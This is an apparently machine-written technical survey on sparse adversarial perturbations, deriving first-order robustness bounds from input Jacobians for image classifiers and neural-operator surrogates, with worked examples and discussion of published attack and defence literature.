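# Sparse adversarial perturbations and first-order robustness bounds from input Jacobians

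## Sparse changes, Jacobians and linear approximation

A sparse adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a few of the numbers that a machine-learning model takes as input, chosen to make its output wrong. The model is usually a neural network, which can be treated here as a function from one list of numbers (the pixel values of a photograph, or the readings of a set of sensors) to another (a score for each possible label, or the pressure at each point of a pipe). The practical problem is to estimate how much an adversary who controls three or ten of the inputs can change the output, without trying every combination of inputs and values. The input Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, gives such an estimate with little computation. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how far each altered input may move.

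### Few inputs or small changes

Most work on adversarial perturbations limits the size of the change but lets it alter every part of the input. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) gives the usual formulation, in which the adversary adds to an input x the change δ that most increases the classifier's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer), subject to a limit on some measure of δ's length. The limit is meant to keep people from noticing the change, but Modas admits that it is only a proxy, because what people notice is subjective.

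Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, studied a sparse adversary that can change one, three or five pixels by any amount. They illustrate the geometry with a three-pixel image, drawn as a point in a cube. Small changes to all the pixels reach a small ball around the point. One-pixel changes reach three straight lines through the point, parallel to the cube's edges and extending to its faces. The lines soon leave the ball, and nearly all of the ball lies off the lines, so safety in one region implies little about the other. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) likewise concludes that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. A defence can still work against both kinds of attack. *USAD* (2026), a study of methods for detecting adversarial inputs, tested sparse attacks separately because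 they distort an image differently, and its detectors caught nearly all of them.

Outside the laboratory, sparse perturbations are often a more natural threat than dense ones. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard give the example of sunlit raindrops on a stop sign in *SparseFool*. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attack networks that stand in for a fluid-flow simulation of a heat exchanger, and their examples are a faulty sensor, a mis-set valve and a corrupted telemetry field. Someone who has tampered with one sensor cannot also make slight changes to the other hundred. The change to a single input may also be large, as when an applicant falsifies one field of a loan application.

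The input x has d coordinates. The *support* of a perturbation δ is the set of coordinates it changes, and δ is *k-sparse* if its support has at most k members. The literature also writes this condition as ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and calls δ an ℓ0 perturbation with budget k. The *per-coordinate budget* ε is the largest change allowed to any one coordinate in the support. Papers on images tend to count pixels instead of coordinates. A colour pixel has three channels, so a budget of k pixels allows changes to up to 3k coordinates.

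The hard part of the problem is choosing the support. Roy and colleagues' networks have 102 inputs, so there are 171,700 possible supports of size three and about 21 trillion of size ten. Modas and colleagues point out that finding the smallest set of pixels that fools a classifier is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

### Bounded changes and any legal value

The word "sparse" covers two different adversaries. One may move each altered coordinate by at most a small ε, while the other may set it to any legal value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second adversary can lower a pixel at 0.2 by 0.2 or raise it by 0.8. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which develops an attack on image classifiers, works in this second setting and warns that "single-pixel moves are not small". The setting can be described as ε = 1, but then the legal range is the only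 limit on each change.

The limits on pixel values matter for sparse attacks. Modas and colleagues took an earlier method that ignored these limits and ran it against a network trained on ImageNet. It fooled the network almost every time while altering 0.037% of the pixels, but its success rate fell to 13% when they clipped the altered pixels to the valid range. Clipping does little harm to an attack that spreads small changes over the whole image, because few pixels come near the limits.

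Roy and colleagues take an approach somewhere between the two. They standardize each input using its mean and standard deviation in the training data, and let the attack replace a value with any other within one standard deviation of the mean. This limits the new value directly, but the size of the change only indirectly. For example, a value two standard deviations below the mean can be replaced with one that is one standard deviation above it, a change of three standard deviations. Their theorems, however, assume a limit ε on the size of the change.

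### The Jacobian and the linear approximation

Early work on sparse attacks already used Jacobians. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) computed the Jacobian of a network that reads handwritten digits, which they called the "forward derivative". They used it to build a saliency map, a ranking of pixels by how much they favour a chosen wrong digit. They altered the best pair of pixels, recomputed the map and repeated. The network gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time, after changes to about 4% of the 784 pixels. Two years later, Su and colleagues attacked networks without derivatives. They used differential evolution, a trial-and-error search that combines old candidates to make new ones. Changing a single pixel fooled the network on between 22.6% and 35.2% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, depending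 on the network, and on 16% of ImageNet images for an older network, AlexNet. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*. They found that evolutionary search still dominates work on one-pixel attacks, and complained of too many toy benchmarks. Roy and colleagues applied the same search to physical inputs instead of pixels.

For a network f with d inputs and m outputs, the *input Jacobian* J is an m × d matrix. The entry in row j and column i is the rate at which output j changes with input i. J is evaluated at a particular input vector x and generally differs at other vectors. Column i contains the effect of input i on every output, and its length, the *column norm* s_i, measures how far the whole output moves per unit change in that input.

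*Automatic differentiation in machine learning: a survey* (2015) works through the function ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at the point (2, 5). If we use this as the first output and add a second output, x₂², the first column of the Jacobian is (1/x₁ + x₂, 0) = (5.5, 0), with norm 5.5, and the second is (x₁ − cos x₂, 2x₂) = (1.72, 10), with norm 10.1. A small change to x₂ therefore moves the first output less than an equal change to x₁ does, but it moves the output vector as a whole further.

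The *first-order Taylor approximation* treats the function as if these rates stayed constant:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

The product Jδ is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by the change to its input. Unchanged inputs contribute nothing, so a k-sparse change involves only k columns, and a worst-case bound needs only the k largest column norms. The length of Jδ is the *linearised error*. The *remainder* is whatever the true change contains beyond Jδ. In the example, changing one input at a time gives:

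| Change | Predicted change in outputs (Jδ) | True change in outputs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 2 to 2.1 | (0.550, 0) | (0.549, 0) |
| x₂ from 5 to 5.1 | (0.172, 1.00) | (0.167, 1.01) |
| x₁ from 2 to 0.1 | (−10.45, 0) | (−12.50, 0) |
| x₂ from 5 to 0 | (−8.58, −50) | (−10.96, −25) |

For moves of 0.1, the linear prediction is off by at most about 3% for either output. For the large moves, it can be too small or too large. It understates by a sixth the effect of lowering x₁, but for x₂ it predicts an output change of length 50.7 when the true length is 27.3. A linear prediction is therefore not inherently conservative. The second output shows why the prediction gets worse for large moves. Its remainder is exactly the square of the move, so increasing the move 50-fold, from 0.1 to 5, increases the remainder 2,500-fold, from 0.01 to 25.

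Smooth functions in general behave like this, and for small moves the error of the linear approximation grows roughly as the square of the move. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves a version of this for pixels. Let λ be an upper bound on how fast the gradient of the classifier's margin (its lead for the correct label) can change as one pixel changes, and let C be the number of colour channels. If the pixel may take any legal value, the linear prediction of the change in margin is wrong by at most λC/2. If each channel can move by at most ε, the bound is λCε²/2. At ε = 0.03 this bound is about 1,100 times smaller, while the largest change the linear model can predict is only about 33 times smaller. The linear approximation can therefore be accurate for a bounded change on a network where it is far from accurate for a full pixel change.

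### What the Jacobian costs

Software computes these matrices by *automatic differentiation*, which applies the chain rule to each elementary operation of a program as it runs and gives derivatives that are exact up to rounding. According to the documentation of JAX, a widely used numerical library, a forward-mode pass carries a small change in one input through to all the outputs and gives one column of the Jacobian. A reverse-mode pass works back from one output to all the inputs and gives one row. The whole matrix therefore takes d forward passes or m reverse passes, and according to the survey, each pass typically takes two to three times the work of evaluating the function once. Reverse mode also has to store intermediate results, so its memory use grows with the depth of the computation.

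An image classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, so ten reverse-mode passes are enough to compute its full Jacobian. The networks of Roy and colleagues have 102 inputs and 15,908 outputs (four quantities at 3,977 points), so the full Jacobian would take 15,908 reverse-mode passes or 102 forward-mode passes. Roy and colleagues instead estimated the column norms from 30 random projections. A standard way to do this is to draw a random weighting of the outputs, run one reverse-mode pass for the weighted sum, and average the squared results over many draws. With 30 draws from a normal distribution, each norm has a sampling error of around 13%. Computing the norms exactly in forward mode would have taken about three times as many passes.

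An attack needs only the gradient of the single number it is trying to increase, such as the size of the output error, rather than the full matrix. One reverse pass computes that gradient, regardless of how many outputs the number depends on. Roy and colleagues attribute the slowness of gradient attacks to the large output, reporting about 50 milliseconds for a gradient step and 2 for a plain evaluation. Based on the operation count alone, the ratio should be closer to 3 than 25, so much of the gradient step's time probably comes from the implementation.

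### Measuring the damage

For a classifier, the natural measure is the *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the correct class scores 4.0, the runner-up 2.5 and a third class 1.0, the margin is 1.5. The attack succeeds when the margin turns negative. The margin is a single number, so its Jacobian has one row, the gradient, which equals the correct class's row of J minus the runner-up's row. The approximation has a kink wherever a different class becomes the runner-up.

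A network that predicts a flow field has no label for an attack to change. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, observe that such regression tasks have no natural margin, and measure how far the output moves instead. This is a different aim from changing a label, since a perturbation that greatly changes a classifier's scores may move the input further from the boundary between labels and leave the label unchanged. Roy and colleagues use the *relative output error*, the length of the change in the output divided by the length of the original output, and count an attack as successful above 30%. In the worked example, moving x₂ from 5 to 5.1 gives a relative output error of 3.7%, and moving it to 0 gives 99%. The error is measured against the network's own clean prediction rather than the true flow, which matters little as long as the clean prediction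 is good (these networks are within about 1.5% of the simulation on ordinary test cases).

### Estimates, bounds, guarantees and attacks

Suppose a classifier has a margin of 1.5 on an image, and the adversary may alter three pixels by at most ε. The Jacobian might give an estimated margin reduction of 1.2 for one such change, but the true reduction may be larger or smaller.

An *upper bound on the linear model* limits how much any permitted change can lower the margin under the linear approximation. For example, every three-pixel change within the budget might lower it by at most 1.4. Balda and colleagues prove a result of this type for perturbations with limited overall size. If ε times a suitable norm of the gradient is less than the margin, no permitted perturbation makes the *linearised* margin negative. The real margin can still fall below zero. If an attack lowers it from 1.5 to −0.2,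 a drop of 1.7, the bound of 1.4 still holds for the linear model, and the remainder accounts for at least 0.3 of the drop.

A guarantee must hold for the real network, so deriving one from the Jacobian requires an upper bound on the remainder for every permitted change. Such a bound is hard to obtain. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error in terms of λ, but measures the quality of the predictions instead of computing λ. Roy and colleagues prove an upper bound on sparse attack error under the first-order model, and rely on a measured linearisation error below 8% to connect it to their networks. Such a measurement can make the bound credible, but it does not cover unsampled changes.

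A successful *attack* finds a harmful change, so the worst possible damage is at least that large. Over a set of test images, guarantees give a lower bound on the robust share and attacks give an upper bound. If a guarantee covers 40% of the images and the best attack breaks 35%, the robust share is between 40% and 65%. A failed attack proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives an example with two networks whose training had included a particular gradient-based sparse attack. That attack left 75% to 84% of the test images unbroken, while a random search that didn't use the gradient left 35% to 61%.

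## What a few input changes can do to a linear model

We assume for now that the network is exactly linear around the input x, so the remainder is zero and the output moves by Jδ. We can picture each column of J as an arrow, c_i, in the space of outputs. The adversary picks up to k arrows, multiplies each by a factor between −ε and ε, and tries to make their sum as long as possible. We number the inputs from most to least sensitive, so that s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_d.

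### The top-k sum bound

By the triangle inequality, a sum of arrows is at most as long as the same arrows laid end to end. For a perturbation with support P, and with the sums running over P, this gives

‖Jδ‖ ≤ Σ |δ_i| s_i ≤ ε Σ s_i ≤ ε (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k)

The second step holds because no single change exceeds ε. The third holds because P has at most k members, so the sum of their column norms is at most the sum of the k largest column norms. The right-hand side is the *top-k sum bound*. The first theorem of Roy and colleagues is the same bound, stated for the relative output error.

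Computing the bound requires only the column norms and a sort, with no search over which inputs to change. The bound is exact if the k longest columns lie along one line, because the adversary can choose signs that make them all point the same way. Otherwise it is usually too high. If the inputs have different budgets, the same proof works after multiplying each column by its input's budget.

### The root-sum-square bound

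How much of that upper bound can the adversary actually reach? For a fixed support, Balda and colleagues point out that some worst case uses the full budget on every input, because a convex function such as ‖Jδ‖² takes its maximum over a box at a corner. So only the signs remain to choose. Writing δ_i = ε r_i, with each r_i equal to +1 or −1, and multiplying out the square gives

‖Jδ‖² = ε² ( Σ s_i² + 2 Σ r_i r_j c_i·c_j )

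where the second sum runs over all pairs of altered inputs. The inner product c_i·c_j is the *cross-term* of the two inputs. It is positive if raising both inputs pushes the output in similar directions, and negative if the two pushes partly cancel.

Now let the adversary choose each sign by tossing a fair coin. The product r_i r_j is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so every cross-term averages to zero, and the average of ‖Jδ‖² is just ε² Σ s_i². At least one outcome of the coin tosses must be as large as the average. Applied to the k most sensitive inputs, this means that some choice of signs satisfies

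‖Jδ‖ ≥ ε √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²)

This is the *top-k root-sum-square bound*. It holds for any angles between the columns. If the columns are orthogonal, every choice of signs gives exactly this value.

For two inputs, the argument follows from the parallelogram law. The two columns are the sides of a parallelogram, and the two sign choices that are distinct up to an overall sign flip give its diagonals. The squared lengths of the diagonals average to the sum of the squared lengths of the two sides, so the longer diagonal is at least the root-sum-square of the side lengths.

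Jiang, Lim and Parvatikar (2026), in *Unbalancing unit vectors*, give the same argument for n unit vectors, showing that some choice of signs always produces a sum of length at least √n. If the vectors are orthogonal, no choice of signs gives a longer sum, so the result cannot be improved without knowing more about the columns. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, apply the random-sign average to a whole Jacobian as a step towards showing that randomly initialised networks have large gradients.

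Balda and colleagues give a greedy rule for finding suitable signs, which the coin-tossing proof doesn't provide. The rule starts with the longest column and adds the others in order of length, giving each one the sign that makes its inner product with the running total non-negative. They present it as a fast approximation that isn't guaranteed to be optimal, but it always reaches the root-sum-square bound. Adding a column c to a running total t gives a squared length of ‖t‖² + ‖c‖² + 2 t·c, and the rule ensures that the last term is never negative, so each step adds at least ‖c‖² to the squared length.

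The proof of the root-sum-square bound requires every input to be free to move by ε in both directions, but a black pixel, for example, cannot get darker. Suppose that two inputs have columns (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and that both can only increase. Raising both by ε leaves the output unchanged, so the best the adversary can do is raise one of them, for an error of ε, which is less than the bound of √2 ε. When each input can move in only one direction, the adversary can still reach at least half the root-sum-square bound. The proof is the same, except that each coin toss decides whether to move an input by ε or leave it alone.

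### How far apart the bounds are

The true maximum of the linearised error lies between the two bounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of k non-negative numbers is at most √k times their root-sum-square, so the bounds differ by a factor of at most √k, which is about 1.7 for three inputs and 3.2 for ten. The factor reaches √k only if the k largest column norms are equal. With norms of 10, 1 and 1, for example, the bounds are 12ε and about 10.1ε.

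Roy and colleagues define the *effective perturbation dimension*, d_eff, to measure this unevenness. It is the square of the sum of all the column norms, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if a single input has all the sensitivity and d if all inputs share it equally. The ratio between the two bounds is never more than √d_eff, because the same quotient computed for the top k columns never decreases as k grows. The average d_eff of their four networks ranges from 1.02 to 31.9. At 1.02, the two bounds agree to within about 1% for any k. At 31.9, √k is a tighter limit on the ratio than √d_eff until k reaches 32.

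A small example shows what the bounds can miss. A linear model has three inputs with columns (3, 0), (0, 2.9) and (2.8, 0), and the adversary can change two of the inputs by up to ε = 0.1 each.

| Inputs changed | ε × sum of norms | ε × root-sum-square | Error with the worst signs | Error with the best signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.59 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.58 | 0.410 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
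| 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.403 |

The true maximum is 0.58, just under the top-k sum bound of 0.59. The root-sum-square bound is 0.417, and an adversary who perturbed the two most sensitive inputs would reach only that value, 28% short of the maximum. Inputs 1 and 3 do better because they push the output along the same line. Ranking inputs by column norm is therefore not enough to find the best support.

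The second theorem of Roy and colleagues also gives an error that the adversary can reach, but a lower one. Its formula takes the sum of squared norms, subtracts twice the absolute value of every cross-term, and then takes the square root, so it matches the root-sum-square bound only if the top k columns are orthogonal. They subtract the cross-terms because their proof fixes the signs in advance, moving each input in the direction that pushes the output further along its current value, and then allows for every cross-term being negative. For inputs 1 and 3 in the example, their formula would give 0.02, the error with the worst signs.

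Even small cross-terms add up in this formula. Ten columns of equal length form 45 pairs. If the cosine of the angle between each pair is 0.05, the subtraction removes 45% of the squared total, and the bound falls from 3.16 column lengths to 2.35. With 21 such columns, the bound is zero. The random-sign argument makes the subtraction unnecessary, so a simpler and stronger theorem can replace theirs.

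Cross-terms of either sign help the adversary, who can choose signs to exploit them. Jiang and colleagues prove that for any symmetric matrix M with zeros on its diagonal, some vector of signs r makes rᵀMr at least as large as the sum of M's positive eigenvalues. They use this lemma for arrows of equal length, but it applies to any Jacobian if we take M to be the table of cross-terms. The squared error that the adversary can reach is then at least ε² times the sum of the squared norms plus the positive eigenvalues. For inputs 1 and 3, the only cross-term is 8.4 and the eigenvalues are 8.4 and −8.4, which raises the lower bound on the error from 0.410 to 0.502, closer to the true value of 0.58. Computing this bound requires only the eigenvalues of a k × k matrix.

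Some cross-terms are unavoidable when the adversary changes more inputs than the network has outputs, because that many columns can't all be orthogonal. Jiang and colleagues show that for n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with n at least m, some choice of signs gives a sum of length at least √(2n − m). They also quote an older bound, √(2/π) n/√m, which is stronger once n is more than about 2.5 times m. If an adversary alters ten colour pixels, or 30 coordinates, in the input to a ten-output classifier, and the columns have equal length, the random-sign argument gives 5.5 column lengths, the new bound 7.1 and the older one 7.6. The top-k sum bound is 30. These refinements make no difference to a sparse attack on a network with thousands of outputs.

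### When the output is a single number

For a classifier's margin, the upper bound is exact because each column of the Jacobian is a single number. The adversary picks the k inputs with the largest gradient entries in absolute value and moves each by ε against the sign of its entry. The margin falls by ε times the sum of those absolute values. With a gradient of (0.5, −2, 1, 0.1), k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the largest possible drop is 0.3. The root-sum-square bound of 0.22 is a valid lower bound on this drop, but it is needlessly low. Balda and colleagues derive the same formula for an attack on one group of inputs, such as the three colour channels of a pixel. When the group contains every input, the rule becomes the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step dense attack.

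The margin's kink where the runner-up changes causes no difficulty if the class scores are linear, because we can treat each rival class separately. For each rival, we compute its gap to the correct class and the largest possible drop in that gap, so a ten-class classifier needs nine such calculations. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 1.5 and a third class by 3.0, and the largest possible drops are 1.4 and 3.2. The third class can overtake the correct class even though the runner-up can't, so if we checked only the runner-up, we would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

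This makes the linear problem much easier for classifiers than for networks that predict a whole field. For a classifier, a single sort finds both the best inputs to change and the signs of the changes, whereas with many outputs both choices depend on the cross-terms.

### Other kinds of budget

In *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) describe the problem using *operator norms*. An operator norm of J is the greatest length that Jδ can have when some measure of δ's size is at most 1. The three measures relevant here are the ℓ1 size (the sum of the absolute changes), the ℓ2 size (the ordinary length of δ), and the ℓ∞ size (the largest absolute change to any one input).

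With an ℓ1 budget, the operator norm is the largest column norm. The triangle inequality gives ‖Jδ‖ ≤ Σ |δ_i| s_i, so a worst-case perturbation puts the whole change on a single input, the most sensitive one. An ℓ1 budget therefore differs from a sparsity limit, although people often use it as a stand-in for one. An adversary with an ℓ1 budget of 3ε would move one input by 3ε, while a 3-sparse adversary limited to ε per coordinate has to spread that change over three inputs.

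For an ℓ2 budget, the operator norm is the largest singular value of J, which standard software can compute. The worst perturbation generally changes every input.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, every input can move by up to ε, and finding the exact worst case is NP-hard when the output has many components. Balda and colleagues cite a hardness proof for a closely related norm, and their later paper connects the problem to MaxCut, the task of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Any graph can be written as a matrix J with one column for each node and one row for each edge, with +1 and −1 at the edge's two ends and zeros elsewhere. If r is +1 for the nodes in one group and −1 for those in the other, each edge between the groups adds 4 to ‖Jr‖², and every other edge adds nothing. Finding the signs that maximize ‖Jr‖² would therefore solve MaxCut,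 which is NP-hard. Semidefinite programming gives approximate answers, but Balda and colleagues say the computation grows with around the sixth power of the number of inputs.

An exhaustive search for the best sparse perturbation is impractical because there are too many possible supports, or sets of inputs to change. The number of sign patterns for each support is manageable. Reversing all the signs leaves the length of the output change unchanged, so three inputs have four patterns to check and ten have 512.

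A k-sparse change with per-coordinate budget ε has an ℓ1 size of at most kε, an ℓ2 size of at most √k ε and an ℓ∞ size of at most ε. The operator norm for each of these input norms therefore gives another upper bound on sparse damage. In the three-column example, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ bounds are 0.60, 0.5803 and 0.65, and the true maximum is 0.58. The ℓ2 bound, √k ε times the largest singular value, is tighter here than the top-k sum bound of 0.59. Roy and colleagues use the ℓ2 bound to explain why one of their networks resists large errors.

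Neither bound is always tighter. If all columns are orthogonal and equally long, the singular-value bound is exact and the top-k sum is too high by a factor of √k. If all d columns are identical, the top-k sum is exact and the singular-value bound is too high by a factor of √(d/k), which is about 5.8 when three of 102 inputs change. Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

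For large outputs, even storing J can be impractical. Balda and colleagues give the example of a network that takes in a 680 × 480 colour image and reproduces it. Its Jacobian has nearly a trillion entries. Following the gradient of the squared output change avoids storing J, but that gradient is zero at δ = 0 because the output change is at its minimum there, so they start from a small random perturbation.

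All of these calculations measure how far the output moves, which is not quite the same as how much worse the prediction gets. If the network already has an error e, its output minus the correct value, then moving the output by Jδ increases the squared error by 2 e·Jδ + ‖Jδ‖², as long as the correct value stays fixed. The first term is a scalar and linear in δ, so the rule for margins gives its exact maximum. The second term is the squared displacement. For a network with a 1.5% error, the first term can exceed the second only while the displacement is below 3% of the output. When an attack moves the output by 30%, the second term is at least ten times as large as the first.

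*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) draws the same distinction using the Jacobian of the error. In its experiments, the results of real attacks followed the error-aligned measure more closely than the operator norm, especially for small budgets. So the displacement bounds are better suited to large failures than to small losses of accuracy.

### What happens as inputs are added

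The number of inputs, d, doesn't appear in either bound, but it affects the column norms. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) begin with a single neuron connected to every pixel. Standard initialization draws the weights at random with a variance of about 1/d, so that the size of the signal doesn't depend on d. The gradient entries are the weights, so their typical size is 1/√d. If an attack moves every input by ε in the worst direction, the effects of all d changes add up and shift the output by about √d ε. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so they shift the output by only about ε, whatever d is.

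A sparse adversary adds up only k entries. If k and ε stay fixed while d grows, the damage falls roughly as k/√d. This step is a derivation from the scaling of the gradient entries and not a result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who studied attacks on all the inputs. The fall is slightly slower than k/√d because the adversary chooses the largest entries, and the largest of many random draws creep upwards as the number of draws increases. Assuming normally distributed weights, the approximate output shifts for the single neuron are:

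| Change to the input | 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 colour image) | 150,528 inputs (224 × 224 colour image) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ±ε on every input | ε | ε |
| Worst-case ±ε on every input | 44ε | 310ε |
| Worst-case ±ε on ten inputs | 0.58ε | 0.11ε |

The larger image makes the dense attack seven times stronger and the ten-input attack five times weaker. In both columns, the ten-input attack has less effect than random noise on the whole image. An adversary who can change so few inputs needs a much larger ε.

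Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the result for dense attacks to deep networks at initialisation. They assume that the weights are independent, random and of the standard size, and that the network uses ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones. They also assume that half of the inputs to these units are blocked. Each class score then has a gradient whose Euclidean length does not depend on d. If the network also treats its inputs symmetrically, as convolutional networks nearly do, the gradient's individual entries shrink like 1/√d and the sum of their absolute values grows like √d. An earlier analysis gave growth proportional to d because it left out the fact that the standard weight size shrinks as the number of inputs to a unit grows.

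Daniely and Mehalel prove a related result for random convolutional networks with smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers. With a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step of constant length changes the predicted label, however large the input. The length of a typical input grows like √d, so the step becomes a smaller fraction of it as d grows. This scaling also gives an estimate of how many inputs a sparse adversary would need to change. Suppose the output is around 1, the gradient entries are around 1/√d, and each input can move by about 1. Changing the label then takes on the order of √d inputs, which is about 55 of the 3,072 inputs (1.8%) or 390 of the 150,528 (0.26%). This estimate is very rough, because it relies on the linear model for large moves.

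To test whether training changes this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a separate network at each size. The sum of the absolute gradient entries still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable to dense attacks, although accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Training on adversarial examples weakened the effect and, when strong enough, removed it.

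This experiment only partly supports the sparse estimate. If the sum grows like √d, the average entry shrinks like 1/√d, but a sparse attack depends on the few largest entries, which need not shrink at the same rate. The network with a d_eff of 1.02 is an extreme case because nearly all of its sensitivity is to one input. Adding a thousand inputs that barely affect its output would leave a one-input attack just as strong.

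## When cross-terms between inputs vanish

If the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal, the root-sum-square bound is exact and the adversary does not need to search over signs. So it matters how often the cross-terms are zero or negligible. But "cross-terms" can refer to two different quantities, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

One is the inner product c_i·c_j of two columns. It appears because we measure the error as the length of an output vector, and it is there even when the model is exactly linear. The other is the *interaction* between two inputs, the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. Interaction depends on the mixed second derivatives ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, which the linear model leaves out altogether. Only the inner product is called a cross-term here. Either quantity can be zero when the other is not:

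| Output of the function | Cross-term at (2, 5) | Length of the mixed second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| (x₁ cos x₂, x₁ sin x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 10 | 1 |

The third function gives the position of the tip of an arm with length x₁ and angle x₂. Lengthening and turning the arm move the tip in perpendicular directions, so the cross-term is always zero. But the inputs still interact, because turning a longer arm by the same angle moves the tip further.

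Researchers who train image generators have tried penalising each quantity. *The Hessian Penalty* (2020) pushes the mixed second derivatives towards zero, so that the effect of changing one input doesn't depend on the others. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2021) instead penalises the squared inner products of the Jacobian's columns. When Wei and colleagues compared the two on simple rendered scenes, the generator trained with the Hessian penalty had two inputs that both moved the object sideways, while the one trained with their penalty separated the factors. Two inputs that do the same thing can have a large cross-term and little interaction, so penalising interaction does little to separate them. Wei and colleagues also argue that orthogonal columns indirectly push the mixed derivatives towards zero. Orthogonality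 doesn't guarantee this, because the arm's columns are orthogonal everywhere and its mixed derivative always has length 1.

### The matrix of inner products

The expansion of ‖Jδ‖² into squared norms and cross-terms also holds for changes smaller than the full budget. In matrix form it is δᵀJᵀJδ, where the d × d Gram matrix JᵀJ has the squared column norms on its diagonal and the cross-terms everywhere else. A k-sparse perturbation involves only the k × k block for its support.

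If the Jacobian's columns are mutually orthogonal, JᵀJ is diagonal and only the squared column norms remain. The squared error is then largest when the support consists of the k most sensitive inputs and each moves by ε, in either direction. The top-k root-sum-square bound is therefore the true maximum, and sorting the inputs once by column norm finds the best support.

Several of Roy and colleagues' theorems depend on this condition. One states that an adversary who changes a single input can do at least 1/√d_eff of the damage of a dense attack. For 102 columns of equal length, d_eff is 102 whether they are orthogonal or parallel. If they are orthogonal, the share is 1/√102, or about a tenth, which meets the bound. If they are parallel, the share is only 1/102, below the bound, because the dense attack can make all the columns add up in the same direction.

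Checking a particular support takes little compute. For a support of ten inputs, ten forward-mode passes give the columns, which have only 45 inner products. Wei and colleagues avoid computing the columns. They move every input a small step up or down at random, measure the squared length of the output change, and take the variance over many draws. If the columns are orthogonal, the length is the same whichever way each input moves, so the variance is zero. Otherwise, after scaling for the step size, the variance is four times the sum of the squared cross-terms over all pairs.

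### Separate outputs and rotated inputs

Two columns are orthogonal whenever no output depends on both inputs. Numerical analysts call such columns *structurally orthogonal*: no row has a non-zero entry in both. This property also saves computation. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2025) explains that software can add structurally orthogonal columns together and still read off every entry, since no two non-zero entries share a row. *Block-Sparse Gauss-Newton Optimization of Finite Basis Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses this property in networks that solve physics equations with a separate subnetwork for each region of space. The same condition applies there to columns for the network's weights instead of its inputs.

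In a network that turns one image into another, some inputs can affect entirely separate outputs. With three layers of 3 × 3 convolutions, each output pixel depends on a 7 × 7 window of the input, so two input pixels at least seven rows or columns apart share no outputs. An adversary who alters only single-channel pixels that far apart gets exactly the root-sum-square error in the linear model. But the adversary can also choose neighbouring pixels, which share most of their outputs. The networks of Roy and colleagues, by contrast, compress the inputs into a few hundred numbers and compute every output from those, so any input can affect any output.

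Columns can also be orthogonal when the inputs affect all the same outputs. Wei and colleagues point out that only the sum of the products has to be zero, so positive products on some outputs can cancel negative ones on others, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Rotating the inputs can always make the Jacobian's columns orthogonal. The singular value decomposition is J = UΛVᵀ, where U and V have orthogonal columns and Λ is diagonal. With respect to the rotated inputs Vᵀx, the Jacobian is UΛ, whose columns are orthogonal. This does not help against a sparse adversary, because changing one rotated coordinate usually changes all the original inputs. An adversary who has tampered with only one sensor can use only that sensor's column of J.

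### The rank limit

Non-zero orthogonal vectors are linearly independent, so the number of mutually orthogonal non-zero columns can't exceed the rank of J, which is at most the number of outputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs, so at most ten of its Jacobian's 3,072 columns can be non-zero and mutually orthogonal. If the outputs are probabilities that sum to 1, the limit is nine, because the entries of each column sum to zero.

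When there are more columns than outputs, some of the cosines have to be large. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the squared cosines among p vectors in m dimensions sum to at least p²/m over all ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself. Ten colour pixels have 30 coordinates, so with ten outputs the sum is at least 90. The vectors paired with themselves contribute 30, so the other 870 ordered pairs have an average squared cosine of at least 0.069, or a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.26. The largest cosine must be at least as big, which *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (2012) gives as the Welch bound.

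A scalar output such as the margin has no orthogonality to use, because the cosine between any two non-zero columns is +1 or −1.

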